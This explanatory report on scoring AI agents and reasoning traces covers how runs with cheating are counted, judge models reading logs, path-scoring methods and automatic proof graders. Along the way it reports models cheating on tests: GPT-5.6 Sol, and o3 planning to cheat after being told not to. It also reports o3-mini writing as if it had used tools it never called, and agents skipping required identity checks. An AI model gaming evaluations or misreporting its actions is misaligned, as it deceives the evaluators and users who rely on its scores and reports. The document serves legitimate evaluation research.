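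The 40.0% covers only 25 of the 50 tasks, so it is not comparable with another model's published score on all 50. Comparisons among the 13 models are safer because all of them were scored on the same 25 tasks. Anyone who has kept an older model's results for each task can also recompute its score on those 25. Using fewer tasks makes the scores less precise, though. If each task is treated as passed or failed, the standard error of a 40% score on 25 tasks is about 10 percentage points, so small gaps between models mean little.

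The scores also depend on which tasks are removed. A team at Amazon had independently flagged 24 tasks, of which 20 were also on the researchers' list. Removing only those 20 would have left 30 tasks and an average between 33% and 35%. The scores would still have risen a lot, but they wouldn't have doubled.

### Fail the run, drop it or repair the task

Suppose an agent makes 100 runs. It succeeds without a shortcut in 40, succeeds with a shortcut in 20 and fails in 40. Counting the shortcuts as failures gives a success rate of 40%. Dropping those runs gives 40 out of 80, or 50%. Repairing the tasks and rerunning the 20 would give between 40% and 60%, depending on how many the agent can solve without a shortcut.

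Dropping the runs amounts to assuming that the agent would have solved half of them without a shortcut, the same rate as in the other 80. That probably overestimates the agent's ability if agents tend to take shortcuts on tasks they find difficult. Counting the runs as failures underestimates it if the agent could have done the task but found the shortcut first.

METR's estimate of the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how runs with cheating were scored. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) put the horizon at about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours, when cheating counted as failure, and beyond 270 hours when it counted as success. *When Benchmarks Become Adversarial* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that dropping the runs with cheating gave about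 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these estimates robust.

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The model's rank therefore depended on how METR treated the cheating. The interval after dropping the cheating attempts is probably so wide because few long tasks were left to base the estimate on. METR's suite had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more at the start of 2026.

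When cheating is rare, it hardly matters whether evaluators fail the affected runs or discard them. If cheating affects 0.3% of runs, either option changes the score by at most 0.3 percentage points. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests discarding the runs when cheating is rare, and adding an automatic check that fails them if rule-breaking is common.

Marking a run as failed is easier to defend if the agent knew the rule. CAISI found that its Cybench instructions had never forbidden looking up flags online. Its CVE-Bench instructions were too strict, banning "any additional information" about a vulnerability even though human researchers would normally read the program's source code. CAISI rewrote both. Clear rules don't necessarily stop cheating, however. When METR told o3 not to cheat on one task, the model still planned to in most runs.

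Repairing the task is the best option when a loophole affects many runs, because only a rerun can show what the agent can do without the loophole. CAISI now runs coding tests offline. For hacking tests, it lets agents install packages and visit approved sites, because they also have legitimate uses for the internet, such as reading documentation. *CVE-Bench v2.0* reports that two of the repairs to that benchmark lowered agents' success rates.

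But repairing tasks makes scores hard to compare, just as removing them does. When METR (2026) revised its suite in January, it removed 15 tasks, updated 53 and added 73. Most of the tasks it removed or changed were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. To compare an older model with a newer one, an evaluator has to test both on the revised suite. Until a rerun is possible, an evaluator can report two scores, one counting shortcuts as failures and the other counting them as successes. If the scores are close, the loophole doesn't matter much, but if they are as far apart as GPT-5.6 Sol's, neither should be presented as the main result.

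### Can a judge model be trusted to read the logs?

Kirgis and colleagues discuss the objection that log analysis only replaces one evaluation problem with another. Agents produce far too many logs for people to read, so evaluators give them to judge models, which also make mistakes. Someone then has to evaluate the judge, then check that evaluation, and so on without end. Log analysis is also expensive, and the evaluator could spend the money on more runs or tasks.

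They reply that looking for one specified behaviour in a transcript is far easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps, so a model that is a poor agent can still be a good judge. They also say that reading logs costs less than producing them. The cost argument is also persuasive because spending more on extra runs would reduce random error but wouldn't correct a faulty task. Running tau-Bench Airline a hundred times would have produced a very precise score, but its faulty tasks would still have made that score wrong.

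Judges' accuracy depends heavily on the question. They were almost perfect at recognising refusals on Cybench. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for detecting cheating on programming tasks, found that a judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases and that extra hidden tests added little. Deciding whether a tau-Bench task was faulty was much harder. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks, of which 66% were on the researchers' list of 25 faulty tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, of which 73% were on the list. Both models found nearly all the listed tasks, but an evaluator who relied on GPT-5 alone would have deleted 12 sound ones. Since the judges examined only failures, agents must sometimes have failed those 12 tasks fairly, so deleting them would have inflated the scores.

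People also disagree with each other. The researchers and the Amazon team gave the same verdict on 41 of the 50 tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with the researchers on 40. Replacing the judge with a second group of people would have removed little of the disagreement on this question.

When a behaviour is rare, false alarms are unavoidable but manageable. If 30 of 10,000 runs involve cheating, a judge that catches 95% of the cheating and wrongly flags 1% of honest runs will flag about 128 runs, of which only about 28 are real cases. A person can check those 128 transcripts, whereas checking all 10,000 would be impractical. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes a system of this kind. Three judge models receive the transcript, the original score, the intended solution and examples of what to flag, and the system averages their confidence. People then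 confirmed every case of successful cheating that CAISI reported.

Missed cases are the harder problem. In the same example, only one or two of the almost 9,900 runs that the judge doesn't flag involve cheating, so checking a few hundred of them would probably reveal nothing. A second detection method is more useful. METR compared a judge model with a search for suspiciously high scores on one set of runs. Both found the same two cases, the judge found two more, and the search found one more, so each had missed something. If the methods' misses were independent, the standard formula for estimating a population from two overlapping counts would give $4 \times 3 / 2 = 6$ cases in all, one more than METR found. But both methods probably miss the subtlest cases, so the true number could be higher.

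The regress therefore ends with people reading a sample, which is enough as long as they can recognise the behaviour. METR warns that they may not always be able to. Its reviewers found cheating easy to spot when the model described its strategy openly, but in other cases they had to know the task well and read the code closely. Some cases also depended on the definition of cheating, which a more accurate judge would not have settled. On one programming task, for example, the model often tried to read an answer file that didn't exist, and METR decided to count that as cheating. What the agent writes can also mislead a judge, and evaluators need to test for that separately.

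## Scoring the path an agent takes through its tools

Log analysis can overturn an outcome score, but evaluators sometimes want a score for the path itself. They have four main ways to produce one. They can compare the agent's steps with a reference path, record which milestones it reached (intermediate states that count as progress), check whether it broke any rules, or count its unnecessary steps. These methods often give conflicting results for the same run, and some penalise good work.

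### One cancellation scored four ways

Suppose an airline customer has booked two flights for the same day by mistake and asks an agent to cancel the later one and refund it. Airline policy requires the agent to confirm with the customer before cancelling anything. The test has a six-step reference path: look up the customer's profile, open the first booking, open the second, ask the customer to confirm, cancel the later flight, and issue the refund. It also has three milestones, which are finding both bookings, cancelling the right flight, and completing the refund.

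Five agents attempt the task:

- Textbook run: the agent follows the reference path exactly.
- Search run: the agent searches for bookings by date, which brings up both flights at once. It then asks for confirmation, cancels the later flight and issues the refund.
- Unconfirmed run: the agent follows the reference path but cancels without asking.
- Wandering run: the agent follows the reference path but opens five unrelated bookings along the way.
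- Unfinished run: the agent follows the reference path but stops before issuing the refund.

| Run | Outcome score | Reference steps matched | Milestones reached | Confirmation rule | Tool calls that were needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 1 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 3 | Kept | 5 of 5 |
| Search | 1 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 3 | Kept | 3 of 3 |
| Unconfirmed | 1 | 5 of 6 | 3 of 3 | Broken | 5 of 5 |
| Wandering | 1 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 3 | Kept | 5 of 10 |
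| Unfinished | 0 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 3 | Kept | 4 of 4 |

The search run is valid and arguably the best of the five. Only reference matching penalises it, ranking it below both the run that broke the airline's policy and the run that never refunded the customer. The rule check flags only the unconfirmed run, and the count of needed calls flags only the wandering one. Milestones add no information about the four successful runs, but they show that the unfinished run completed most of the task.

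The scores also depend on the details of each method. The comparison in the table allows extra steps between the reference steps. If the evaluator required an exact match, the wandering run would fail along with the search run. If the evaluator only counted steps, the unconfirmed run would look more efficient than the textbook run, because it skips the step of asking the customer.

### Valid paths that the test's author didn't expect

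Companies that build agents advise against strict reference matching. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls checks for a particular sequence of tool calls "too rigid", because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers didn't anticipate. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* gives similar advice for complex tasks and suggests asking a judge model whether the agent's steps solved the problem safely. An evaluator could instead list every valid path, but that quickly takes too much work.

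A finer measure of similarity doesn't solve the problem. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Latent Feature Extraction for Process Data via Multidimensional Scaling*, define the distance between two action sequences of lengths $L_i$ and $L_j$ as

$$d = \frac{f+g}{L_i+L_j}$$

$g$ is the number of actions that appear in only one of the sequences, and $f$ is the total number of places the shared actions have moved, divided by the length of the longer sequence. In the search run, the confirmation, cancellation and refund each come two places earlier than in the textbook run, so $f = 6/6 = 1$. Four actions appear in only one of the two runs, so $g = 4$ and the distance is $5/10 = 0.5$. The unconfirmed run is only 0.12 from the textbook run, so by this measure breaking the policy is a much smaller departure than using a better search.

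Tang and colleagues used the distance to describe how people's paths vary, not to score them, and they had no reference path. In the PIAAC survey of adult skills, features they extracted from these distances predicted people's scores in other subjects, such as literacy and numeracy, better than whether a person had solved the item. Paths therefore contain information about ability, but being far from one approved path isn't in itself a sign of low ability.

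Outcome scoring can also penalise an agent for departing from an unstated reference path. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy while booking a flight on τ²-bench, the successor to tau-Bench. It failed the test as written, although Anthropic considers its solution better for the customer. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) found tau-Bench tasks where the check of the final database penalised legitimate alternatives that other checks in the benchmark accepted. Scoring the end state alone avoids rigidity only if the evaluator has allowed for every acceptable end state.

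### Rules that must not be broken

A rule check lets the agent take any path within the rules. This suits work with a written policy, such as customer service. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes AgentPex, a tool that uses a language model to extract rules from an agent's instructions and uses judge models to check each run against them.

One of their examples resembles the cancellation above. A customer with seven bookings suspected that some were mistakes, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet found and cancelled the two that clashed with others. The benchmark gave the run a perfect outcome score, but AgentPex gave it 85 out of 100. The agent had messaged the customer and called a tool in the same turn, which its instructions forbade, and had made subjective remarks, such as that the new itinerary made more sense. AgentPex also penalised it for not reopening the bookings to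 check that the cancellations had worked. That requirement came from a language model's predicted plan for the task, so this part of the score is closer to reference matching than to a rule check.

Of 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet got a perfect outcome score, 48 broke at least one rule. By far the most common violation was combining a message with a tool call, which accounted for 449 of the 723 instances that Sharma and colleagues counted. OpenAI's o4-mini never did this, and it had the best average score of the three models for following workflow rules. But it was also the only one that skipped a required identity check before changing a customer's account, which it did seven times. An airline would presumably consider that worse than combining a message with a tool call. A rule score therefore needs to weight violations by the harm they could do, and the evaluator needs to avoid counting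 a single mistake twice when it breaks two overlapping rules.

Cao and colleagues are stricter, counting a success on tau-Bench only if the run also passes six yes-or-no checks. The checks cover whether the agent followed the policy, described the policy and the customer's data accurately, did what it claimed to have done, respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions. Between 27% and 78% of the runs that succeeded under the original scoring failed at least one check, depending on the model and the type of task. In the retail tasks, Mistral Large 3's success rate fell from 68% to 16% and Kimi K2 Thinking's fell from 61% to 27%, which put Kimi K2 Thinking ahead. GPT-5 stayed ahead of both but fell from 79% to 58%.

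The researchers read all 131 successful airline runs that the judge model had flagged and confirmed about 95% of them. This shows that false alarms were rare, but it does not measure how many violations the judge missed. Some of the violations may also result from faults in the benchmark, because some airline tasks expect actions that break the policy, so no agent can succeed on them without breaking it. The all-or-nothing rule is severe, as Cao and colleagues acknowledge, because misdescribing a fare condition disqualifies a run just as issuing an unauthorised refund does.

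### Milestones when nearly every run fails

If every run fails, an outcome score can't distinguish an agent that nearly finished from one that never started. Human tests have the same problem. In one PIAAC item, people mark every club member in a spreadsheet who is eligible to be club president. In figures from *Analyzing Process Data from Computer-Based Assessments* (Hwangbo, Park and colleagues, 2026), none of the 1,341 Americans who took the item earned the full three points, but their average was 1.1. Scoring the item as right or wrong would have given them all the same score.

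A simple model shows why partial credit is useful on long tasks. Suppose an exercise has 30 steps, each of which depends on the one before, and an agent has the same probability $p$ of completing each step it reaches. The agent finishes the exercise with probability $p^{30}$ and completes $p + p^2 + \dots + p^{30}$ steps on average.

| Chance of completing each step | Chance of finishing | Average steps completed |
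|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% | 4.0 |
| 90% | 4% | 8.6 |
| 95% | 21% | 14.9 |
| 99% | 74% | 25.8 |

An evaluator who ran the 80% and 90% agents ten times each would probably see no more than one success between them, although the 90% agent gets twice as far on average. At higher percentages, the chance of finishing becomes the more sensitive measure. It more than triples between 95% and 99%, while the average number of steps rises by about three-quarters.

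Folkerts and colleagues (2026) used this kind of score for long cyber exercises in simulated networks. No model finished, but newer models completed more steps than older ones, and agents completed more steps when they could use more tokens.

Models have since begun to finish such exercises. Once every run reaches the last milestone, milestones no longer separate the strongest models, so evaluators have to compare completion rates, cost or time, or build a harder exercise. Milestones are still useful for weaker models and for finding where failed runs stop.

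Milestones also have weaknesses. Giving equal credit for each one implies that they are equally hard, but a real exercise may have ten easy steps followed by one that stops almost everybody. Two agents can then score nearly the same even though one is much closer to getting past the obstacle. Milestones can also turn into a reference path if the evaluator defines them as actions. In the cancellation task, the search run reaches the milestone "has found both bookings" but would have missed "has opened both bookings".

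### TRACE: judging steps without a reference path

*Beyond the Final Answer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) proposes TRACE, a framework that scores a path without comparing it with an approved one. It is for agents that work in a loop, where at each step the agent writes a short thought, chooses a tool, gives it an input and receives an output.

TRACE stores each tool call, with its tool, input and output, as one piece of evidence in an "evidence bank". This structured list is meant to be easier for a judge model to work with than a long transcript. The judge then produces three scores.

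For efficiency, the judge looks at the final answer and selects the smallest set of evidence needed to support it. If $\mathcal{E}_n$ is the full bank and $\mathcal{E}_{\min}$ is the selected set, the score is

$$\text{Efficiency} = \frac{|\mathcal{E}_{\min}|}{|\mathcal{E}_n|}$$

The wandering run above would score 5/10, or 0.5. Kim and colleagues calculate efficiency only for runs that reach the right answer.

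For hallucination, the judge checks whether each thought follows from the evidence the agent collected before that step. The score is the share of steps whose thoughts don't follow from that evidence. For adaptivity, the judge looks at what the agent does after a tool fails. The agent gets credit if it acknowledges the failure and tries a sensible alternative, but not if it keeps calling the broken tool.

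The researchers tested the framework on paths with known flaws. They took correct paths from GTA, a benchmark of tool-use tasks that involve images, and made other valid versions by reordering steps. They then inserted and labelled unnecessary steps, unsupported thoughts and calls to unavailable tools. Five judge models assessed the resulting paths, once with the evidence bank and once by plain judging, where the model read the whole path. The table gives the percentage of labels that each judge got right, with plain judging first and TRACE second.

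| Judge model | Efficiency | Hallucination | Adaptivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.1 → 94.6 | 89.7 → 95.2 | 98.8 → 99.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.5 → 94.2 | 94.4 → 95.4 | 98.0 → 97.0 |
| o3-mini | 90.2 → 94.1 | 94.7 → 94.7 | 96.6 → 96.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.6 → 90.0 | 89.0 → 96.0 | 98.2 → 98.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.7 → 70.5 | 89.6 → 93.8 | 79.0 → 85.3 |

The evidence bank helped most with efficiency, where every judge improved by 4 to 15 percentage points. It made little difference to adaptivity except for the smallest model, and GPT-4.1 got slightly worse. On a second dataset, which tested only efficiency, the smallest model improved by 19 points and the others hardly changed. These results are encouraging, but the researchers planted the flaws themselves, and an unnecessary step inserted into a clean path is probably easier to spot than one an agent takes for a plausible reason.

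TRACE also handled reordered paths well. Kim and colleagues used it with Claude Sonnet 4 to score only correct and efficient paths that differed in the order of their tool calls. The efficiency scores averaged 98.7 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 1.3. An earlier method, which checks whether each step is consistent with the state before it, averaged 77.3 on the same paths, with a standard deviation of 10.0.

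The efficiency score measures how much of the collected evidence the agent needed, not whether a shorter path existed. The textbook run and the search run would both score 1, although one used five calls and the other three. ARC-AGI-3 avoids this problem by comparing the number of actions with the number that people needed. TRACE may also penalize an agent for checking its work. If an agent reopened the booking after cancelling it, the answer "I have cancelled your flight" wouldn't depend on that evidence, so the judge could reasonably call the step unnecessary. AgentPex marked a run down for leaving out this check.

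The researchers then used TRACE to compare nine agents on GTA. GPT-4.1, o3-mini and Qwen-72B all had an overall accuracy of 52% or 53%, but when a tool failed, GPT-4.1 and Qwen-72B found a sensible alternative about 80% of the time and o3-mini about 63% of the time. Four judges gave Claude Sonnet 4 scores from 0.77 to 0.95 on this measure, called adaptivity, and the exact fractions suggest that it had encountered only 22 failed tools. Differences of a few points between agents may therefore reflect the choice of judge.

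The hallucination score can mislead in a different way. Mistral-7B had a near-perfect score, with 99.9% of its steps free of unsupported thoughts, but its accuracy was under 2%. It stopped when it decided it couldn't continue, and an agent that does very little has few chances to make things up. TRACE also counts a true statement as a hallucination if the agent took it from its own knowledge rather than from a tool. That may be sensible for bookings and prices, which change, but for stable facts it measures whether the agent followed a rule about sources rather than whether it was right.

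### A compliance checklist for research agents

*Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems* (Gritta, Paul and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluations of agents in critical fields such as medicine and finance should always include a process score. It proposes that an expert write a list of yes-or-no questions for each task. A judge model answers the questions from the full trajectory, and the compliance score is the percentage of yes answers. A weighted version deducts more for risky omissions. The questions are as independent as possible, so an agent that makes an early mistake can still earn credit for what it does later.

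The researchers tried this on 20 research tasks with 133 questions in total. Fifteen tasks came from GAIA, a public benchmark, and the researchers wrote the other five so that no agent could find the answers online. They ran three models in the same scaffold.

| Model | Compliance, GAIA | Accuracy, GAIA | Compliance, new tasks | Accuracy, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.6 | 53.3% | 79.8 | 80% |
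| GPT-4.1-mini | 70.2 | 33.3% | 79.6 | 60% |
| o3-mini | 44.3 | 40.0% | 39.7 | 40% |

The accuracy figures are very rough because there are so few tasks. On GAIA, o3-mini leads GPT-4.1-mini by a single task. The compliance gap is harder to dismiss, and it fits what Gritta and colleagues saw in the logs, where o3-mini often wrote as if it had used tools when it had not. They used GPT-4.1 as the judge for these scores, and it agreed with human annotators on about 96% of the GAIA questions and 98% of the new ones.

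One of the new tasks is to find the total points scored by Formula One drivers over 28 in a particular race. GPT-4.1-mini and o3-mini both gave the wrong answer, but GPT-4.1-mini had a weighted compliance score of 97 and o3-mini had 25. GPT-4.1-mini had researched the race properly and then picked the wrong drivers, while o3-mini never looked up the race calendar and invented much of the rest. An outcome score of 0 for both would have hidden this difference, which matters to anyone trying to improve the agents.

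GPT-4.1 answered correctly but scored only 84, because it added up the drivers' points itself instead of using the code tool. GPT-4.1-mini answered incorrectly but scored 13 points higher, because the weights penalized skipping the code tool more than choosing the wrong drivers. Without weights, GPT-4.1 would have scored 92, or 11 questions out of 12, and the two would have tied, since GPT-4.1-mini apparently also missed just one question, the one about which drivers qualified. Gritta and colleagues say that the weights are up to the expert and that using the code tool was mandatory. That is fair if the score is meant only to measure compliance with a protocol, but it would be a strange measure of research skill.

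### Skill or conformity

Educational testers have more experience of telling the two apart. In PISA's Climate Control item, the one with the sliders, the path does seem to reflect skill. Greiff, Wüstenberg and Avvisati (2015), in *Computer-generated log-file analyses as a window into students' minds?*, searched its logs for students who varied one control at a time. These students did better on the item and on the problem-solving test as a whole. The second result is more important because it suggests a more general ability, whereas varying one control at a time is almost the only way to solve this item with confidence.

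*Automatic Scoring of Items in PISA 2012 Problem Solving* (2018) notes that some other items in the same test gave credit for the strategy as well as the solution. In one item, students had to buy the cheapest ticket for four subway trips from a simulated machine. They got full credit only if they looked at both plausible tickets before buying the cheaper one, and partial credit if they bought either without comparing. A student who bought the right ticket straight away might have guessed, so here the comparison is reasonable evidence of skill. The scoring rule also lets students look at the tickets in either order.

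The United States Medical Licensing Examination scores actions in more detail. In its computer-based case simulations, candidates order tests and treatments for a simulated patient while simulated time passes. The scoring compares their decisions with expert doctors' policies. Candidates earn credit for appropriate and timely actions and lose it for unnecessary or dangerous ones. This method combines something like milestones, rule checks and a measure of wasted steps, without requiring a single correct sequence.

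Checklists in medical education show how a path score can go wrong. *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) compared 14 medical students, 14 trainee family doctors and 14 experienced family doctors, who each interviewed actors playing patients. Examiners filled in a checklist of what each participant covered and also rated the interview as a whole. The experienced doctors got the best overall ratings and the worst checklist scores. The usual explanation is that experts need fewer questions to reach a diagnosis, so they skip items that novices work through. But the experienced doctors' diagnoses were not significantly more accurate than the novices', so the evidence for their superior skill is the examiners' overall ratings.

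Johnston, Sawyer and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern in *Comparison of a dichotomous versus trichotomous checklist for neonatal intubation*, when they asked 23 medical staff to insert a breathing tube into a mannequin of a newborn. Average scores on an 18-point checklist rose from 6.3 for people who had never done the procedure successfully on a patient to 13.8 for those who had done it 30 to 100 times, but fell to 10.5 for those with more than 100 successes. However, checklist scores correlated strongly (0.85) with the raters' overall judgement of skill, and even more strongly with how clearly the person had exposed the airway. The most experienced staff may therefore have performed worse on the mannequin, rather than skipped steps they didn't need. The groups were also very small, and later research on medical examinations has often found that checklist scores rise with training.

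The contrast between the two studies suggests that evaluators can test an AI agent's path score by comparing it with a separate measure of quality, such as success on unfamiliar tasks or experts' ratings of the finished work. If agents with better path scores also do better on that measure, the path score probably reflects skill. If stronger agents get worse path scores, as the experienced doctors did in the study by Hodges and colleagues, the score mostly measures how closely an agent follows the way the test's author would have done the task.

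Conformity can still be worth measuring. An airline needs its agent to confirm a customer's identity every time, even if the agent could guess correctly from the conversation, because the rule protects against the rare wrong guess. A compulsory calculator is harder to judge, and Sharma and colleagues ask whether an agent that adds two prices correctly without the required tool has made a mistake or taken a sensible shortcut. Skipping the calculator hardly matters for two prices, but using it is part of doing the job well when an invoice has 200 lines. An evaluator could compare error rates with and without the tool on sums of different lengths, and require it only where skipping it leads to mistakes. If the airline wants the calculator used regardless, perhaps so that auditors can check the figures, the evaluator should report its use as compliance and leave it out of the capability score.

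## Scoring written reasoning step by step

A grader scoring a reasoning trace has to decide whether each written step follows from the ones before it. The trace has no record of events to check, unlike an agent's log, which shows, for example, which flight the agent cancelled. This method assesses the trace as a written argument and does not establish whether the written steps actually produced the answer.

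### One solution, two grades

Suppose a model has to find the largest constant $C$ for which $a+b \ge C\sqrt{ab}$ holds for all positive numbers $a$ and $b$. It writes:

1. $C$ can be no larger than the smallest value of $(a+b)/\sqrt{ab}$.
2. If $a=b=1$, this ratio is 2.
3. If $a=1$ and $b=4$, it is 2.5, and if $a=1$ and $b=9$, it is about 3.3.
4. The ratio is therefore smallest when $a=b$, so $C=2$.

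The answer is right and step 4 is true, but three examples don't prove that step for every pair of positive numbers. The missing one-line proof is that $(\sqrt{a}-\sqrt{b})^2$ is never negative, so $a+b$ is never less than $2\sqrt{ab}$.

A grader who checks the validity of each step accepts the first three and rejects the fourth. The solution gets 75% if the score is the share of valid steps, and 0 if every step has to be valid. A grader who looks for the first error records that it occurs at step 4. The share of valid steps depends on how the grader divides the text, since splitting the two examples in step 3 into separate steps would raise it to 80% without changing the argument. The all-or-nothing score avoids that problem, but it gives this solution the same mark as one with no valid steps.

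Mathematical olympiads instead mark proofs from 0 to 7, using a rubric that divides the points among the parts of a proof. Here a rubric might give 2 points for showing that $C$ can't exceed 2 and 5 for proving that the ratio never falls below 2. Steps 1 and 2 together complete the first part, so the solution earns 2 out of 7. Under a stricter rubric, it could earn nothing. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) includes a marking scheme for an American olympiad problem that gives no credit for specific examples alone.

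Step grading also works outside mathematics. *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues, 2025) divides models' answers to law-school questions into premises and a conclusion. The soundness score is the share of premises without errors, and a separate label marks correct conclusions drawn from false premises. The judge model recognised between 86% and 94% of the sound premises, depending on which model had written them. That is good for a single step, but the errors compound. If a judge accepts each sound step 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will accept every step of a flawless ten-step argument only 35% of the time. An all-or-nothing score from such a judge penalises models for writing more steps.

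### Origins in training research

Researchers first graded steps in order to train models. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato et al., 2022) compared feedback on final answers with feedback on each step. Both led to similar numbers of wrong answers, but models trained with feedback on answers alone more often reached right answers through faulty reasoning. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) describes a process reward model, which predicts whether each step is correct. It was trained on solutions whose steps people had labelled up to the first mistake.

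Stopping at the first mistake saves graders work and spares them from deciding whether a step that builds on a false one is valid. It suits solutions that go straight from question to answer. But many newer models backtrack after a mistake and start again, and a grader who stops at the first error would fail their solutions even if the final argument is sound.

### IneqMath: right answers without proofs

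The clearest measurement of the gap between answers and reasoning in mid-2025 came from Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*. Their benchmark, IneqMath, has 200 test problems written by medallists of International Mathematical Olympiad standard. Each problem asks either for the best constant in an inequality, as in the example above, or for the relation between two expressions, such as "greater than or equal to". A judge model can therefore check the final answer easily, and four more judges look for particular faults in the steps:

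- The toy case judge looks for general conclusions that rest only on specific examples.
- The logical gap judge looks for missing steps and unsupported claims.
- The approximation judge looks for rounded numbers, such as 1.414 for $\sqrt{2}$, that affect the argument.
- The calculation judge converts the arithmetic into computer code and checks the results.

A solution counts as correct overall only if all five judges pass it. The solution above would fail the toy case check and probably the logical gap check. The rounded 3.3 would be harmless because nothing depends on it.

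Grok 3 mini gave the right answer to 71.5% of the problems, the best result among the 29 models, but only 6.0% of its solutions also passed every step check. For OpenAI's o1, the figures were 62.5% and 8.0%. Across all models, 85.0% of solutions had a logical gap and 59.7% generalised from examples, while only 6.8% had a calculation error.

The judges are accurate enough to support a gap of this size. Sheng and colleagues compared them with human labels on 80 solutions. The toy case judge agreed with the labels 91% of the time, the logical gap and approximation judges 96%, and the calculation judge only 71%. The calculation judge flagged very few solutions in the main test, so most of its disagreements are probably errors it missed, which would make the overall scores too high. They also tried a single judge that checked for every fault at once, but it agreed poorly with the human labels.

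Some later models did much better. The table combines the original results with later ones from the IneqMath leaderboard. As of February 2026, the newest models on the leaderboard were from August 2025. The last column is the share of right answers whose steps also passed.

| Model and token limit | Right answer | Right answer and all steps pass | Share of right answers that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
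| Grok 3 mini, 10,000 | 71.5% | 6.0% | 8% |
| o1, 10,000 | 62.5% | 8.0% | 13% |
| o3, 10,000 | 37.0% | 21.0% | 57% |
| o3, 40,000 | 72.0% | 37.0% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 10,000 | 7.0% | 6.0% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 30,000 | 68.0% | 43.5% | 64% |
| Grok 4, 40,000 | 76.0% | 8.0% | 11% |
| GPT-5, 30,000 | 66.5% | 47.0% | 71% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 mini both scored 6.0% in the original test, for opposite reasons. Grok 3 mini usually reached the right answer but failed the step checks. Gemini rarely gave a right answer within the 10,000-token limit, presumably because it ran out of tokens, but when it did, its steps nearly always passed. With a limit of 30,000 tokens, Gemini's overall score rose to 43.5%. A higher limit didn't help o1, which scored 7.5% with 40,000 tokens.

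Grok 4 had the best answer score on the leaderboard, yet only 14.0% of its solutions passed the logical gap check, compared with 69.0% of GPT-5's. It may have solved the problems properly but written very little down. The judges assess only the submitted response, so a terse write-up of a sound argument can fail just as a lucky guess does. The instructions called for rigorous steps, so failing Grok 4 is fair if the claim is about whether a model writes complete proofs on request. But before claiming that it can't prove these inequalities, an evaluator should ask it to fill in the gaps.

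### Where automatic proof graders fail

Assigning partial credit is harder for a judge model than deciding whether a solution is right or wrong. *RefGrader* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia et al., 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro as a marker of olympiad solutions, on a scale where 0 means no progress, 3 partial progress, 5 one small flaw and 7 a perfect proof. On a set of solutions to 2025 problems, its mark was within one point of the human mark only 32% of the time. Giving every solution the most common mark would have come that close 56% of the time. Gemini could tell nearly complete proofs from the rest, but it marked weak and partial ones too generously.

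Mahdavi and colleagues suggest that a grader can't judge how far a partial proof has got without a way to finish it by the same route. They therefore have the model find the reference solution most similar to the attempt, break that solution into its main ideas, and divide the seven points among those ideas before marking. This brought the model's marks closer to those of human graders.

Ma and colleagues built a similar grader, ProofGrader. It gives o3 the problem, a reference solution and a marking scheme, runs the model five times and takes the median mark. They tested it on 435 proofs that three models had written and experts had marked. Its marks differed from the experts' by 0.93 points on average and were within one point of them 78% of the time. When two experts marked the same proof, their marks were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time.

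Most of that accuracy depends on the reference material. Without it, o3's scores from a single run were off by 1.68 points on average and were 1.7 points too high for the weakest proofs. In one case, o3 called a proof "essentially correct" and scored it 7, but scored it 1 when given the reference solution and marking scheme, because a key inequality failed for some values.

Even with the reference material, ProofGrader overscored 10.8% of proofs by more than a point and underscored 12.2% by more than a point. The researchers read 50 of the proofs with large errors. Some of the overscored proofs had the sections and lemmas that the marking scheme expected, but were built around a false central claim. For example, in a solution to a 2025 Asia Pacific olympiad problem, o3 did several pieces of algebra correctly but rewrote a key condition incorrectly, so a whole range of number pairs wrongly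 seemed to satisfy it. A marking scheme makes it easier to overscore such proofs, because a grader can match a passage to each listed part without checking the claim that connects them. ProofGrader also treated some false claims as true but unjustified, and deducted too little.

ProofGrader under-marked other proofs for different reasons. DeepSeek-R1 began one solution with wrong equations, started again and finished with a valid proof. A human marker would grade the final argument, but ProofGrader also deducted marks for the abandoned attempt. In other cases, it penalised the same flaw twice, or marked a trivial step as unjustified and then rejected everything that depended on it.

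A model shouldn't grade its own work in a comparison. ProofGrader, which is built on o3, made large errors most often on o3's proofs, and Gemini, tested as a grader with the same reference material, gave its own proofs 1.4 points too many. A grader's measured accuracy also depends on the quality of the proofs. ProofGrader's average error fell to 0.43 points on solutions from two much weaker models, where about 70% of the solutions deserved 0. A grader validated on poor proofs may do considerably worse on good ones, where the mistakes are subtler.

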